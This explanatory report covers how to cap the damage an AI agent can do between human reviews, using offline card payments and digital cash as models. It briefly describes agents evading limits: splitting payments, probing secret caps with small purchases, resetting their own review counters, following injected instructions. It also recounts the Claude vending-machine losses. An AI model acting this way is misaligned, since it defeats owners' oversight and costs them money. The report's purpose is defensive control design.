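# Limiting what an AI agent can do between human reviews: lessons from offline payments

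## What it means to limit an agent between reviews

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools that act on the world, such as by sending email, paying a supplier or deleting files. Companies now let agents work unwatched for hours, and often check what they did only afterwards. Limiting an agent between reviews means deciding in advance how much damage it can do before the next one. Payment cards have worked on this principle for decades. When a shop's terminal cannot reach the customer's bank, the shop may still accept the card within preset limits, and the parties settle accounts later.

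*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop in which an agent runs. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes what happened and starts over. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, converts the model's output into tool calls and can hold a call until somebody approves it. Many turns of the loop affect nobody, because the agent is only reading a document or writing in its own scratch file. The actions worth limiting are external actions, which are tool calls that change something outside the agent's own workspace, such as a payment, a sent message or the deletion of a shared file.

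Oversight of AI agents can be real-time or intermittent. Under real-time oversight, a person or an automated monitor checks each external action soon enough to stop it. Under intermittent oversight, the action takes effect first and someone looks at the record later. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, includes "limited or intermittent human oversight" in its description of an agent.

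Two easily confused lengths of time matter under intermittent oversight. The review interval is the time between checks of the agent's actions. The detection lag is the time from a harmful action until someone or something able to stop the agent notices it. A monitor that raises an alarm within minutes makes the lag much shorter than the interval. If a reviewer reads the log and misses the harmful action, the lag continues past the review, perhaps until a customer complains. It also continues if a clerk spots an odd invoice but can't halt the agent. The lag also depends on the kind of work. As Reid and colleagues point out, errors in software surface quickly and a program can often check the output, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it.

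### Why a person cannot approve everything

The simplest safeguard for one agent that does a few things a day is to have a person approve every external action. This becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. Suppose an agent takes 40 external actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each. Reviewing one agent's actions then takes 20 minutes of every hour, and fifty agents produce nearly 17 hours of review work every hour. Reviewers also tire and start approving actions without judging them carefully. Each agent has to wait for every approval, so it effectively stops working when the approver goes home, which removes most of the reason for delegating the work.

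*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who hands an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Should the agent come back for consent, and if so, on which matters and how often? In law and economics, monitoring is a standard remedy for the problems that arise when one person acts on behalf of another, but Kolt doubts that it carries over to systems that work at such speed and scale. Reid and colleagues list the same problem as a failure mode, "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene".

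The tasks are also getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on that update, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, or roughly 40 hours, a figure it takes from the news site The Information.

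That figure measures how long the task would take a human, not directly how long an agent would run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes this distinction and reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. If "several" meant three, an agent that started a 40-hour task at six in the evening would finish after seven the next morning. The human hours are also approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the pace of growth barely changed under different assumptions, but that one plausible kind of error in the human timings would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92, and even 17 hours is longer than a working day.

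Task length also doesn't measure the number of external actions. A long debugging job may contain none until the last step, while an agent answering customers' refund requests may take hundreds in an afternoon. METR would not count the refunds as a long task, because it treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. So a fairly weak agent can build up a large exposure if the work is repetitive and someone leaves the agent running.

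A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon, and a failed attempt can send emails and spend money just as a successful one can. The failures may also be concentrated in certain tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent keeps repeating a kind of job it always gets wrong, its losses will add up until something stops it, with no successes to offset them.

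### Four kinds of limit

A per-action limit is the largest single action the agent may take without asking. It is equivalent to the floor limit in card payments. A cumulative limit is the largest total the agent may reach since the last review, in money or number of actions. A rate limit restricts how much the agent may do in a given period, for example 40 actions an hour. A time limit restricts how long it may act before it must stop and wait.

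A per-action limit is the easiest of these to understand and to get around. An agent that may pay £100 at a time can pay £1,000 in ten parts, and a long run of small mistakes has the same effect as deliberate evasion. Gardhouse and colleagues recount a case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude manage a small office vending machine. By the end of the month the business had lost money, after Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. No single sale was large. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A per-action limit might have stopped the PlayStation giveaway, but it would have done little to prevent the losses on the cubes.

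A cumulative limit looks like a rate limit, but it resets only when someone has reviewed the agent's actions, while a rate limit resets with the clock. Suppose an agent has a daily limit of £500 that resets at midnight, and a manager checks it at six on Friday evening and next at nine on Monday morning. The agent can spend £500 on Friday night, £500 on Saturday, £500 on Sunday and £500 early on Monday, for a total of £2,000 before anyone looks. Under a cumulative limit of £500, it would have to stop at £500 and wait for the review. If the manager falls ill on Monday and the review is delayed, the daily limit lets the agent spend another £500 after each midnight, while the cumulative limit still lets it spend nothing more.

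Any of the four can be a hard limit, which blocks the action, or an alert, which only reports it. An alert at £500 that somebody reads the next morning may shorten the detection lag, but by then the payments have gone out and more may have followed. A hard limit needs an enforcement point, which is a component outside the agent's reach that checks each action against the limits before it happens. A sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to spend no more than £500 is not an enforcement point, because the model that might go wrong is also applying the rule. Reaching a hard limit need not end the task, because the agent can ask for more and carry on with other work in the meantime.

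### The most an agent can lose between reviews

These limits combine into a simple bound. Write C for the cumulative limit, p for the per-action limit, n for the number of actions the agent may take between reviews, r for the fastest rate at which it can cause loss, and d for the detection lag. The loss L between two reviews then satisfies

L ≤ min(C, p × n, r × d).

Each term is a ceiling on the total. The total cannot exceed C because the enforcement point blocks any action that would take it over. It cannot exceed p × n because there are at most n actions and none exceeds p. It cannot exceed r × d because losses build up no faster than r and someone halts the agent after time d. All three ceilings hold at once, so the total cannot exceed the lowest. If a system lacks one of the limits, the bound omits that term.

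If an agent may take 40 actions an hour at up to £100 each, and a person reviews it every 12 hours, it can take 480 actions between reviews and lose £48,000. If nobody notices anything before the review, the third term gives the same figure, since £4,000 an hour for 12 hours is also £48,000. Adding a cumulative limit of £500 reduces the most the agent can lose to £500, without changing the review schedule or the per-action limit. To get the same result from the per-action limit alone, the owner would have to cut it from £100 to about £1.04, and the agent could then buy hardly anything.

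Faster detection could limit the loss in principle. At £4,000 an hour, a monitor would have to notice the first bad payment and stop the agent within seven and a half minutes to keep the loss under £500. But while the owner can set C, p and n, the lag d can only be forecast, because it depends on how quickly people and monitors respond on a bad day.

The r in the formula has to be the fastest rate the agent can reach over a period as short as the lag, which can be far higher than the hourly average. If the rate limit counts actions per clock hour, the agent can take 40 actions in the last minute of one hour and 40 more in the first minute of the next, and so lose £8,000 in two minutes.

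A low cumulative limit can stop legitimate work. If the agent's ordinary purchases average £10, it reaches £500 after 50 of them, or 75 minutes, and sits idle for the rest of the 12 hours. Working the full 12 hours would take £4,800. At that rate of spending, the owner can keep the agent working only by reviewing more often or raising the limit. An organisation therefore has to choose its limit and review interval together. The limit has to cover normal spending between reviews, and that whole amount is at risk if something goes wrong.

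The limit also applies to only one agent over one interval. Fifty agents with a £500 limit each can together lose £25,000 without any of them exceeding it. Sharing one £500 limit among them would leave each with £10, too little for most purchases. Losses add up over time too, because a review that misses the problem still resets the counter. With two reviews a day, an agent that loses £500 in every interval will lose £30,000 in 30 days while staying within its limit.

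This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the limit is enforced. The enforcement point has to detect every external action and count it correctly, and the agent must have no other route to the same result. A cap on the payment tool achieves little if the agent can also issue refunds from the shop's admin page or email a supplier to order goods on account.

The other assumption is that harm can be measured in the unit the limit counts. In the vending machine case, no money left the account at the moment Claude gave away the PlayStation, so a cap on payments would have missed the loss, even though it had an obvious price. An email that discloses a customer list costs nothing to send, and its harm may have no price. A limit on the number of emails would count that email, but would give it the same weight as a lunch invitation.

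Evidence on whether limits hold comes from past offline payments and their failures, mathematical results and simulations about budgets that many agents share, and the controls that companies now sell for agents. Studies of what later review finds and can reverse help show whether the count captures the harm, as do attempts in other fields to cap harms that have no price.

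## How offline card payments and offline digital cash are limited

Before shops had terminals connected to the banks, a cashier took a card payment by pressing the card's raised numbers onto a paper slip. The shop sent the slips to its own bank, and days could pass before the customer's bank learned of the purchase. The shop could accept payments below a set amount, called its floor limit, without asking for approval. For a larger purchase, the cashier telephoned an authorisation centre, which approved or refused it. Card companies sent out printed lists of stolen and cancelled cards, and cashiers were supposed to check each card against them.

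A floor limit on its own is a per-action limit with no cumulative limit. If the floor limit was £50, a thief could buy £49 of goods in each of twenty shops and take £980 in a day without prompting a telephone call. Only the printed list could stop this, and it worked only after the owner had noticed the theft, the card company had printed the card's number and the list had reached the shops by post. The detection lag therefore included the time taken to print and post the list.

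According to Kjemtrup's analysis for Denmark's central bank, *Offline card payments as a payment contingency measure* (2023), payment chips date from the 1990s and were meant to make card payments more secure and keep them working where connections were poor. A chip can store a running total of the money spent with the card, and that total stays on the card from shop to shop.

### Three checks in the shop's terminal

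Most payment cards follow EMV, a standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. EMVCo's *EMV Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) sets out what the card and the terminal must do during a payment. It is good evidence of how compliant equipment behaves, but not of how much fraud the rules prevent.

Suppose a customer inserts a card to pay £70 at a terminal with a floor limit of £100. The terminal reads the card's data and uses a digital signature to check that the card is genuine, and the customer enters a PIN. The terminal then has to determine whether it can safely accept the payment without contacting the customer's bank.

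The terminal first checks the payment against a floor limit. If the limit is £100, a payment of £100 or more fails this check and a payment of £70 passes. To stop a customer from splitting one large purchase into two small ones, the terminal may also keep a short log of recent payments. If the card is in the log, the terminal adds its most recent logged payment to the new one and compares the sum with the floor limit. A customer who paid £70 a minute ago and now pays another £70 would fail, because the sum is £140. But three payments of £40 would pass, because the terminal adds only the latest logged payment and the sum never exceeds £80. The log also covers only one terminal, so a customer can avoid this check by paying at another till.

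The second check picks some payments at random and sends them to the bank for approval even though they are below the floor limit. The card network sets a target percentage for small payments, a higher maximum percentage for payments just under the floor limit, and a threshold at which the percentage starts to rise. Above the threshold, it rises in a straight line:

percentage = target + (maximum − target) × (amount − threshold) / (floor limit − threshold).

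Suppose the target is 10%, the maximum is 70%, the threshold is £40 and the floor limit is £100. A £70 payment is halfway between the threshold and the floor limit, so its percentage is 10 + 60 × 30/60 = 40. The terminal draws a whole number from 1 to 99 and sends the payment to the bank if the number is 40 or less. A £20 payment is below the threshold, so the terminal sends it to the bank only if the number is 10 or less.

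With these settings, a thief making five £70 payments has about a 7.5% chance that none of them goes to the bank. Splitting roughly the same amount into seventeen £20 payments raises the chance to about 16%, but it requires many more visits, and at least one payment will still usually go to the bank. That helps only if the bank has a reason to refuse the payment, such as a report that the card is stolen. The check also needs a working connection, and EMVCo does not require terminals that are always offline to support it.

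The third check, velocity checking, counts the payments the card has made since it last reached its bank. The chip keeps a transaction counter and stores the counter's value at the last online payment. The terminal compares the difference between the two with two limits that the bank has stored on the card, the lower and upper consecutive offline limits. If the counter is at 57 and the stored value is 52, the difference is 5, which exceeds a lower limit of 4 but not an upper limit of 8.

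Once a card passes the lower limit, the bank wants the next payment to go online if the terminal can connect. If it can't, the card may keep working offline until it passes the upper limit. When the terminal can't read the counter, or the counter shows an impossible value, the terminal treats both limits as exceeded, so the holder can't get more offline payments by deleting the count.

The same pair of limits would help the agent in the earlier example, which reached its £500 limit after 75 minutes and then sat idle. With a lower limit of £250, it would request a review after about 38 minutes and keep working while it waited. A reviewer who responded within the next 38 minutes would prevent any idle time, and the agent could still lose at most £500.

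### How the terminal and the card decide

The terminal records each problem the checks find as a flag, then compares the flags with two sets of rules. The customer's bank stores one set on the card. The other set is in the terminal and comes from the acquirer, the company that handles card payments for the shop. For each flag, either set can require the terminal to refuse the payment, to send it to the bank, or to refuse it if the bank can't be reached. If the two sets differ, the terminal follows the stricter rule.

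This lets a bank respond to each problem differently when the terminal can't reach the bank. For example, it could accept a payment that the terminal picked at random for an online check, since random selection is no sign of fraud, but refuse one above the floor limit.

If the bank's rules on going online are missing from the card, the terminal applies the strictest version, so any flag makes it send the payment online, or refuse it if there is no connection. If the acquirer's rules are missing, the terminal treats them as blank. EMVCo strongly recommends that acquirers at least set the rules for failed authentication. Otherwise a forger could make a card whose own rules never send a payment online or refuse it, and the terminal would approve all its payments offline.

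The terminal then requests one of three responses from the card: approve, decline or go online. The card runs its own checks and can give a stricter response than the terminal requested, but not a more lenient one. For example, the card can decline or require going online when the terminal requests approval, but it can't approve the payment offline when the terminal requests going online. The response includes a code that the chip computes from the payment details using a secret key. The bank also has the key, so it can later confirm that the code came from that card.

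### The counters inside the card

EMVCo lets the bank that issues a card choose most of the checks the card performs, but it also publishes a common design that banks can adopt. In this design, the card has a lower and an upper limit on the number of offline payments, and another pair on their total amount. If a payment takes the card over either lower limit, the card goes online when the terminal can connect. If the terminal can't connect, the card declines any payment that takes it over either upper limit. The bank may allow an exception for unattended machines that never connect, such as some parking meters.

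These counters have to be somewhere the cardholder can't change them, so a payment card keeps them in a secure element, a chip built to resist tampering that runs only a few programs and stores secret keys. The terminal can send the chip a few commands, and none of them lets the cardholder turn back the count. A counter in the shop's terminal would miss purchases in other shops. A counter in an ordinary phone app would be easy to cheat, because the user could save a copy of the app's data, spend up to the limit, and restore the copy.

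When the card next goes online, the bank's reply to the terminal includes a code that the card uses to verify that the reply came from the bank. With this reply, the bank can leave the counters unchanged, reset them to zero, add the current payment to them as if it had happened offline, or set them to their upper limits. Setting them to their upper limits stops offline spending but still allows online payments, which is useful if the bank has begun to doubt the customer. The bank can also disable the card.

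EMVCo also allows banks to configure cards so that the counters reset after any online payment, even if the card has not verified the bank's reply. The card then relies on the terminal's report that it reached the bank, so a false report could in principle reset the counters. For an agent, the permission to reset a limit needs as much protection as the limit itself, because an agent that can mark its own work as reviewed has no cumulative limit.

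To see how the counters work together, suppose a card has a lower limit of £120 and an upper limit of £200 on its offline total, and lower and upper limits of 4 and 8 on the number of payments. The shops approve small payments offline when the card allows it, and the bank has chosen to reset the counters to zero on contact with the card. The connection fails after the third payment.

| Payment | Connection | Offline total if approved | Result |
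|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | Working | £30 | Approved offline |
| £60 | Working | £90 | Approved offline |
| £45 | Working | £135 | Above the lower limit, so the card goes online. The bank approves and resets the total to £0 |
| £80 | Down | £80 | Approved offline |
| £70 | Down | £150 | Above the lower limit, but below the upper one: approved offline |
| £60 | Down | £210 | Declined |
| £20 | Down | £170 | Approved offline |
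| £35 | Down | £205 | Declined |

The card declines the £60 payment but approves a later one for £20, because a declined payment doesn't add to the total. The card will approve at most £200 across all shops until it reaches the bank again. If every purchase during the outage had been £10, the card would have reached its limit of eight payments first, after spending only £80.

### How large the limits are

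The Nordic countries have recently raised their offline limits so that people can still buy food, medicine and fuel if the card system fails for days. *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), a memo from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, sets out what banks, card networks and shops agreed. The floor limit is at least 2,000 kronor per payment, in line with the €200 that several other European countries use. Each card also has a cumulative limit, which must cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases. Shops must be able to store seven days of offline payments, and their terminals must always try to connect before approving anything offline. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* confirms that the arrangements have been in place since 1 July 2026.

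The Swedish group took the longest outage it wanted to cover, worked out what a household would need to spend in that time, and made that amount the minimum for the limit.

The Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* describes a single limit of 50,000 krónur per card for necessities, which banks may raise for particular cards. Customers first have to make one ordinary payment with the card and PIN, which updates the chip with its offline allowance.

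Kjemtrup found that international cards in Denmark typically had offline limits of a few thousand kroner. An average Dane spent about 100 kroner a day on food, medicine and fuel, and a family of four about 250, so most people could get by for around ten days. Dankort, the Danish national card, has a much higher limit of 20,000 kroner per card, according to *Instructions for Service Staff* (2025), a guide for shops from the Nordic payment processor Nets. That would cover the family's essentials for 80 days, but a thief with the card and PIN could also spend that much during an outage.

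These limits apply per card, so the bank's exposure to a customer with two cards is the sum of both limits. Kjemtrup suggests that people consider carrying a second card in case the first one fails. Similarly, a company that gives an agent two payment accounts with separate caps is exposed to the sum of both caps.

Danish banks and card companies typically don't tell customers their offline limits. Kjemtrup gives competition as one reason and the risk of misuse as another, because during an outage the bank can't block a card or stop an overdraft. A customer who knew the limit could plan to spend up to it. But secrecy makes it harder for honest customers to plan for an outage, and Kjemtrup suggests that banks may need to publish the limits. Keeping a limit secret would be harder with an agent, because it can find the limit by making small purchases until one fails.

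### Limits of zero, and limits that banks can change

A floor limit can also be zero, which sends every payment to the bank. Nets' *Visa Zero floor limit* (2023) tells merchants that Visa has required this since 18 October 2019, although shops with special agreements could keep nonzero limits. The rule removes the risk of spending that the bank doesn't see, but it makes each sale depend on a working connection.

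Visa has since made exceptions. According to *Be prepared* (2025), Danmarks Nationalbank's guide for shops, Visa allows many of its cards to approve payments offline in certain situations and in selected trades such as supermarkets, pharmacies and petrol stations. Oliver Wyman's *Open For Business*, a report that Visa commissioned, lists offline approval with chip and PIN as a new Visa feature expected in 2026, typically for essential purchases and with spending limits. Visa is also a party to the Swedish agreement. Requiring a person to approve everything an agent does would have the same drawback as the zero floor limit. Visa's exceptions suggest that one way to reduce it is to give the agent a small allowance for the few things that have to continue when nobody is available.

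A limit set when the bank issues a card may be wrong two years later, if the customer has lost a job or built up a good record. Banks can change some limits on an existing card by sending it a script, a set of commands that travels with the bank's reply to an online payment. The terminal passes the commands to the chip, which carries them out. The Swedish agreement relies on scripts or replacement cards to raise the limits for existing cardholders.

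Cryptomathic's *Mastering Offline Card Updates* says Mastercard recommends that, from 2027, banks be able to change offline limits this way. Cryptomathic sells software for doing so, which gives it an interest in presenting the recommendation as important. The article suggests issuing cards with low offline limits and raising them once the customer's history justifies it. It also notes that a script can fail to reach the card, so the bank needs to record the result and try again later.

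A bank can't use a script to lower a card's limit during an outage, because the script needs the connection that has failed. The card keeps its existing limit until the connection returns. If an agent works through a network connection, its owner can usually change its limit at the enforcement point at any time, but it is hard for the owner to know that a change is needed.

### Contactless payments

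Contactless payments are limited for a different reason, because the customer taps the card without entering a PIN and the main danger is that someone else is using it. EU rules from 2018 on how banks must authenticate customers cap a payment without a PIN at €50. The bank must also ask for the PIN or another full check once contactless payments since the last check exceed either €150 in total or five in number, and it can choose which of these two limits to apply.

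How much a thief can take depends on whether the bank limits the number of payments made without a PIN or their total value. With a limit of five payments, a thief could make five payments of €50 and take €250, while a limit of €150 would allow only three. The limit on value is also more convenient for someone who mostly buys coffee, since they could buy fifty coffees at €3 before needing a PIN, rather than five.

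Entering the PIN restarts this count, whereas an offline counter restarts when the card contacts the bank. A contactless payment can go online and still count towards the €150, because the bank has seen the payment but doesn't know who is holding the card. In the UK, Worldpay's *Final reminder* (2019) told merchants that Visa and Mastercard had cut the contactless floor limit to zero, so every tap had to go to the bank. Offline contactless payments are possible in Denmark, but Kjemtrup notes that their limits are much lower than those for payments with a PIN. Companies could likewise check separately whether an instruction came from an agent's owner and whether the agent's recent actions were sound, because the first check doesn't establish the second.

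### Accepting first and asking the bank later

In the payments described so far, the card approves the purchase at the till. Shops can also use store-and-forward, which the card industry usually calls deferred authorisation. The shop hands over the goods, stores the payment request in its terminal, and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. The bank therefore approves or refuses the payment after the customer already has the goods.

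The EMV Migration Forum's *Merchant Processing During Communications Disruptions* (2016), a guide from a US industry body, describes how a shop can take a card payment when it can't reach the bank. The card produces a request to go online when the terminal asks for one. When no reply comes from the bank, the card and terminal end the attempt with a decline. The shop can still keep the original request and send it later, letting the customer leave with the goods even though the chip has declined the payment.

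The £200 ceiling in the earlier example therefore gives no protection when shops use store-and-forward. After the card declined the £60 payment, the shop could have accepted it anyway, and every other shop the customer visited that day could have done the same. The only limits are those each shop sets for itself, and no shop can see what the others have accepted.

According to Kjemtrup, the customer's bank usually bears all or part of the loss from an offline payment if the shop followed the card company's rules. But the EMV Migration Forum warns that under store-and-forward, the shop may have to bear the loss if the bank later refuses the payment. The shop may also bear the loss from a force post, in which it sends the payment straight for settlement without requesting approval.

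This gives each party a reason to set its own limits carefully. A bank that sets a card's offline limit too high loses its own money, and a shop that accepts a store-and-forward payment for a £900 television risks its own stock. A company that sets generous limits for its AI agent may not have the same reason to be careful, because the customers who receive wrong advice, or the supplier whose order falls through, can suffer much of the harm.

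Store-and-forward has become popular despite the risk because it works with phone wallets such as Apple Pay, while offline approval needs the physical card. *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*, an April 2026 notice from the Danish Payments Council, reports that adults with a Danish card can now pay offline by card or phone at most nationwide supermarket chains for at least a week. Oliver Wyman credits Visa's version of store-and-forward with keeping many merchants trading during Spain's April 2025 blackout, but warns of higher fraud and liability risks in longer crises.

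When the connection comes back, the terminal sends its stored payments to the acquirer. The acquirer pays the shop, and the customer's bank takes the money from the customer's account and pays the acquirer. Payments from different shops may arrive out of order. The EMV Migration Forum advises banks not to refuse a payment just because its transaction number is out of sequence, but to use the numbers to find duplicates and reconcile records. Numbering an agent's actions the same way would help a reviewer spot duplicates and missing entries.

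### Offline digital cash

With a card, the bank moves the money later, but offline digital cash moves immediately from one device to another and needs no bank to settle the payment. Many central banks have studied this as a feature of a central bank digital currency (CBDC), electronic money that a central bank issues to the public.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, examined options for offline payments with central bank digital currency (CBDC) in its Polaris project. *A handbook for offline payments with CBDC* (BIS, 2023) distinguishes three modes. Suppose Anna pays Ben £20 while both are offline, and Ben wants to pay Carla with the money.

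In a fully offline system, Ben can pay Carla immediately, and nobody ever has to connect. An intermittently offline system also lets Ben pay Carla immediately, but each purse (the software that holds the money) has limits that eventually stop it from working until it synchronises with the central system. In a staged offline system, Ben has the £20 but can't spend it until he connects and the payment becomes final.

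The modes differ in how far a fraud can spread. Suppose Anna has hacked her purse and the £20 is counterfeit. In a staged system, the money gets no further than Ben. In a fully offline system, it can pass through any number of purses, and the central bank might never see it. In an intermittently offline system, it can circulate for a while, but each purse that handles it must eventually connect, which gives the central bank a chance to notice.

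Of these, intermittently offline money most resembles an agent with a cumulative limit, since both stop working until someone has checked them. The staged mode suggests a different protection, in which the agent acts but nobody can use the result until after the review. For example, an agent could place an order with a supplier on condition that nothing ships before Monday, or publish a price list to a test page that customers can't see. This lets the agent keep working and makes mistakes easier to fix.

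Designers of offline money also use holding limits, which cap how much one device can hold. If someone loses a phone with a holding limit of £200, they lose at most £200 of offline money. But a holding limit doesn't cap spending over time. A market trader could repeatedly receive £150 and spend it on stock, moving thousands of pounds a day without ever holding more than £200. An agent whose prepaid wallet refills automatically can also spend more over time than the wallet can hold, so its owner needs to limit the refills as well as the balance.

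The limit also depends on the secure element working. Someone who breaks into the chip and can create money at will is no longer bound by that device's limit. Other people's devices still limit how much each can accept, but the forger can pay many people.

The digital euro is the largest current plan for offline money of this kind. The European Commission's 2023 proposal would make both online and offline payments available from the start, and would let the Commission cap offline payments and holdings. In October 2025 the European Central Bank said it could begin a pilot in mid-2027 and be ready to issue the currency in 2029 if EU legislators adopted the regulation during 2026.

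### Identifying people who spend the same money twice

A secure element is meant to prevent double spending, which means paying two people with the same digital money. In *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1988), David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor proposed digital coins that don't need a secure element. A customer can spend the same coin twice, but doing so almost certainly reveals their identity to the bank. Customers who spend each coin only once remain anonymous.

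The method depends on splitting an identity number into two halves that each look random alone. Suppose the customer's account number is 4271. The customer picks a random number, say 9805, and finds the number that gives 4271 when the two are added digit by digit, ignoring carries. That number is 5476, because 9 + 5 ends in 4, 8 + 4 ends in 2, 0 + 7 is 7, and 5 + 6 ends in 1. Anyone with both halves can add them this way to get the account number. The paper does the same with binary digits.

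Each coin contains many such pairs, say 20. Every pair encodes the same account number with different random halves, and each half is sealed so that the customer can open it separately. When the customer pays, the shop chooses at random which half of each pair the customer must open. The shop learns only one half of each pair, so it can't work out who the customer is. It later sends these halves to the bank to claim the money.

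If the customer spends the coin again, the second shop makes its own random choices. The chance that it picks the same half as the first shop in all 20 pairs is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If any choice differs, the bank receives both halves of that pair and adds them to get the account number.

A dishonest customer might try to put a false number in the coin, so the bank checks before issuing it. The customer prepares 40 sealed pairs, and the bank picks 20 at random for the customer to open. If those 20 all contain the right account number, the bank signs the other 20 without seeing inside them. BIS uses the term "blinding" for hiding a message from the party that signs it. The customer doesn't know in advance which pairs the bank will pick, so a coin with many false pairs is very likely to fail the check.

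The bank learns who cheated only after the loss. A customer could spend a £10 coin in 300 shops before any of them contacted the bank, and so take £2,990 more than the coin was worth. The bank would then have to recover the money, which may be impossible if the customer has left the country or has no money. The scheme works mainly as a deterrent, and the loss is limited only by how many shops the customer can reach before the first deposits arrive.

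Signed logs that link each action to a particular agent and owner would also show who was responsible for a loss, which would give the owner a reason to be careful. But deterrence would do little to prevent losses when an agent makes an honest mistake or follows instructions an attacker has slipped into a document, because the agent isn't weighing the risk of getting caught.

### Matching payment controls to agent controls

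Controls that compare a number with a limit carry over to agents most directly. Others carry over less well for two reasons. First, a payment chip does one narrow job and the cardholder can't make an offline chip payment without it, whereas an agent may have several tools that lead to the same result. Second, when a card contacts the bank, the bank automatically checks the account and its list of stolen cards within moments. A person reviewing an agent has to judge whether its actions were right, which takes longer and can go wrong.

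| Payment control | Agent equivalent | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor limit | Per-action limit | Close for actions with a price |
| Terminal's log of recent payments | Adding together recent actions with the same recipient or purpose | Close, though an agent can split a task across recipients |
| Random selection for online approval | Sending a random sample of actions to a person first, with larger actions more likely to be chosen | Close if a person is available |
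| Lower offline limit | Requesting a review while continuing to work | Close |
| Upper offline limit | Cumulative limit that blocks further actions | Close if every external action counts towards it |
| Secure element | Enforcement point outside the agent's reach | Loose: the agent may have other routes to the same result |
| Bank resets the counters | Reviewer resets the cumulative limit | Loose: the reviewer must judge the work as well as confirm contact |
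| Script that changes a card's limits | Owner changes limits at the enforcement point | Close, and usually easier for an agent |
| Contactless limits before a PIN | Limits on actions before the owner confirms an instruction | Loose: confirming who gave the instruction doesn't show that the action is right |
| Store-and-forward | Acting first and reviewing later | Loose: the party that accepts the risk may not bear the loss |
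| Staged offline money | Delaying when others can rely on the agent's action | Loose: many actions take full effect at once |
| Holding limit | Prepaid wallet without automatic refills | Close for spending; no equivalent for harms without a price |
| Block list of stolen cards or devices | Withdrawing the agent's passwords and access keys | Close if every service checks them before acting |
| Identifying double spenders | Signed logs that link actions to an agent and its owner | Loose: the threat of exposure doesn't prevent mistakes |
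| Settlement after reconnection | Reconciling the action log with what the owner authorised | Loose: amounts can match even when the action was a mistake |

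## What happened when offline limits failed

Evidence of how offline limits fail comes from press reports of bank breakdowns and from researchers who test payment equipment. In three closely reported breakdowns, customers took money they did not have after their bank stopped checking balances properly.

### New York, 2001: a daily limit with no overall total

The Municipal Credit Union, a member-owned lender for New York City employees, kept its computers near the World Trade Center. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, power cuts and phone faults stopped it from checking whether members had enough money for their withdrawals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Post-9/11 Thefts From ATM Lead to N.Y. Arrests*, officials left the cash machines running because closing them would have caused members more hardship.

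NYCE, the network that processed the withdrawals, approved them on the credit union's behalf within limits the credit union had chosen. The limit was $200 a day at first, according to American Banker's *Industry Lessons from 9/11 ATM Cash Grab*. Ten days after the attacks, the credit union raised it to $500 so members could pay for rent and groceries. NYCE checked the PIN, a list of cards linked to fraud and the daily limit, but it did not track how often each card was used for withdrawals.

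The $500 daily limit reset without anyone checking the accounts, so one card could withdraw $20,000 in 40 days. A nurse whose account was already overdrawn made 54 withdrawals and owed $18,111 by the end of October. On each of six days in a row, she apparently took at least $1,000, twice the limit. A NYCE vice president suggested that some members had several cards for one account, and that the network gave each card its own $500 limit.

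NYCE sent the credit union a record of the withdrawals every night. But the credit union could not compare the withdrawals with the balances or tell NYCE whom to block, because its customer database was down. It discovered the losses in October. Similarly, a reviewer who has no record of what the owner authorised cannot check an agent's log against it.

More than 4,000 members overdrew their accounts by at least $1,000, and the total loss was about $15 million. Some did so by accident and repaid the money when asked. The machines still showed balances from before the attacks, which would have misled anyone who relied on them. The credit union offered repayment agreements, but by August 2002 many members had repaid little or nothing. In June 2003, ATM Marketplace (2003) reported that prosecutors had charged 118 members, each accused of stealing at least $5,000.

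A cumulative limit of $1,000 per member until the database returned would have lowered the maximum total overdraft for 4,000 members to $4 million. It would also have stopped an honest member with $3,000 in the account from withdrawing more than $1,000. Lowering the daily limit would have helped less. Pulse, a rival network, had a standard limit of $125 a day for such outages, which would still have allowed withdrawals of $5,000 per card over 40 days.

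### Ireland, 2023, and Ethiopia, 2024: news of the gap spreads

On 15 August 2023, a fault took down Bank of Ireland's app and online banking, while its card and cash-machine services kept working (Law Society of Ireland, *BoI services working again after outage*, 2023). Cash withdrawals were normally limited to €500, but Finnerty (2023) reports in *Bank of Ireland issue statement following ATM chaos* that many people moved at least twice that amount to accounts at Revolut, an app-based bank, and could then withdraw it with their Revolut cards. Bank of Ireland had no working balance check and no limit that covered both withdrawals and transfers.

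The Bank of Ireland glitch lasted for hours, from Tuesday into early Wednesday (Grantham-Philips, 2023, *Social media frenzy about ‘free money’ at Bank of Ireland ATMs*). Social media posts about it led to queues at cash machines across the country. *Bank of Ireland fixes 'free money' glitch after ATM rush* (DW, 2023) quotes a man in one queue who doubted he would get away with it but thought it was "worth a shot". The bank said it would debit the money from customers' accounts. Early coverage gave no reliable count of the customers involved or the sum recovered, so the case is better evidence of how word of the glitch spread than of what it cost.

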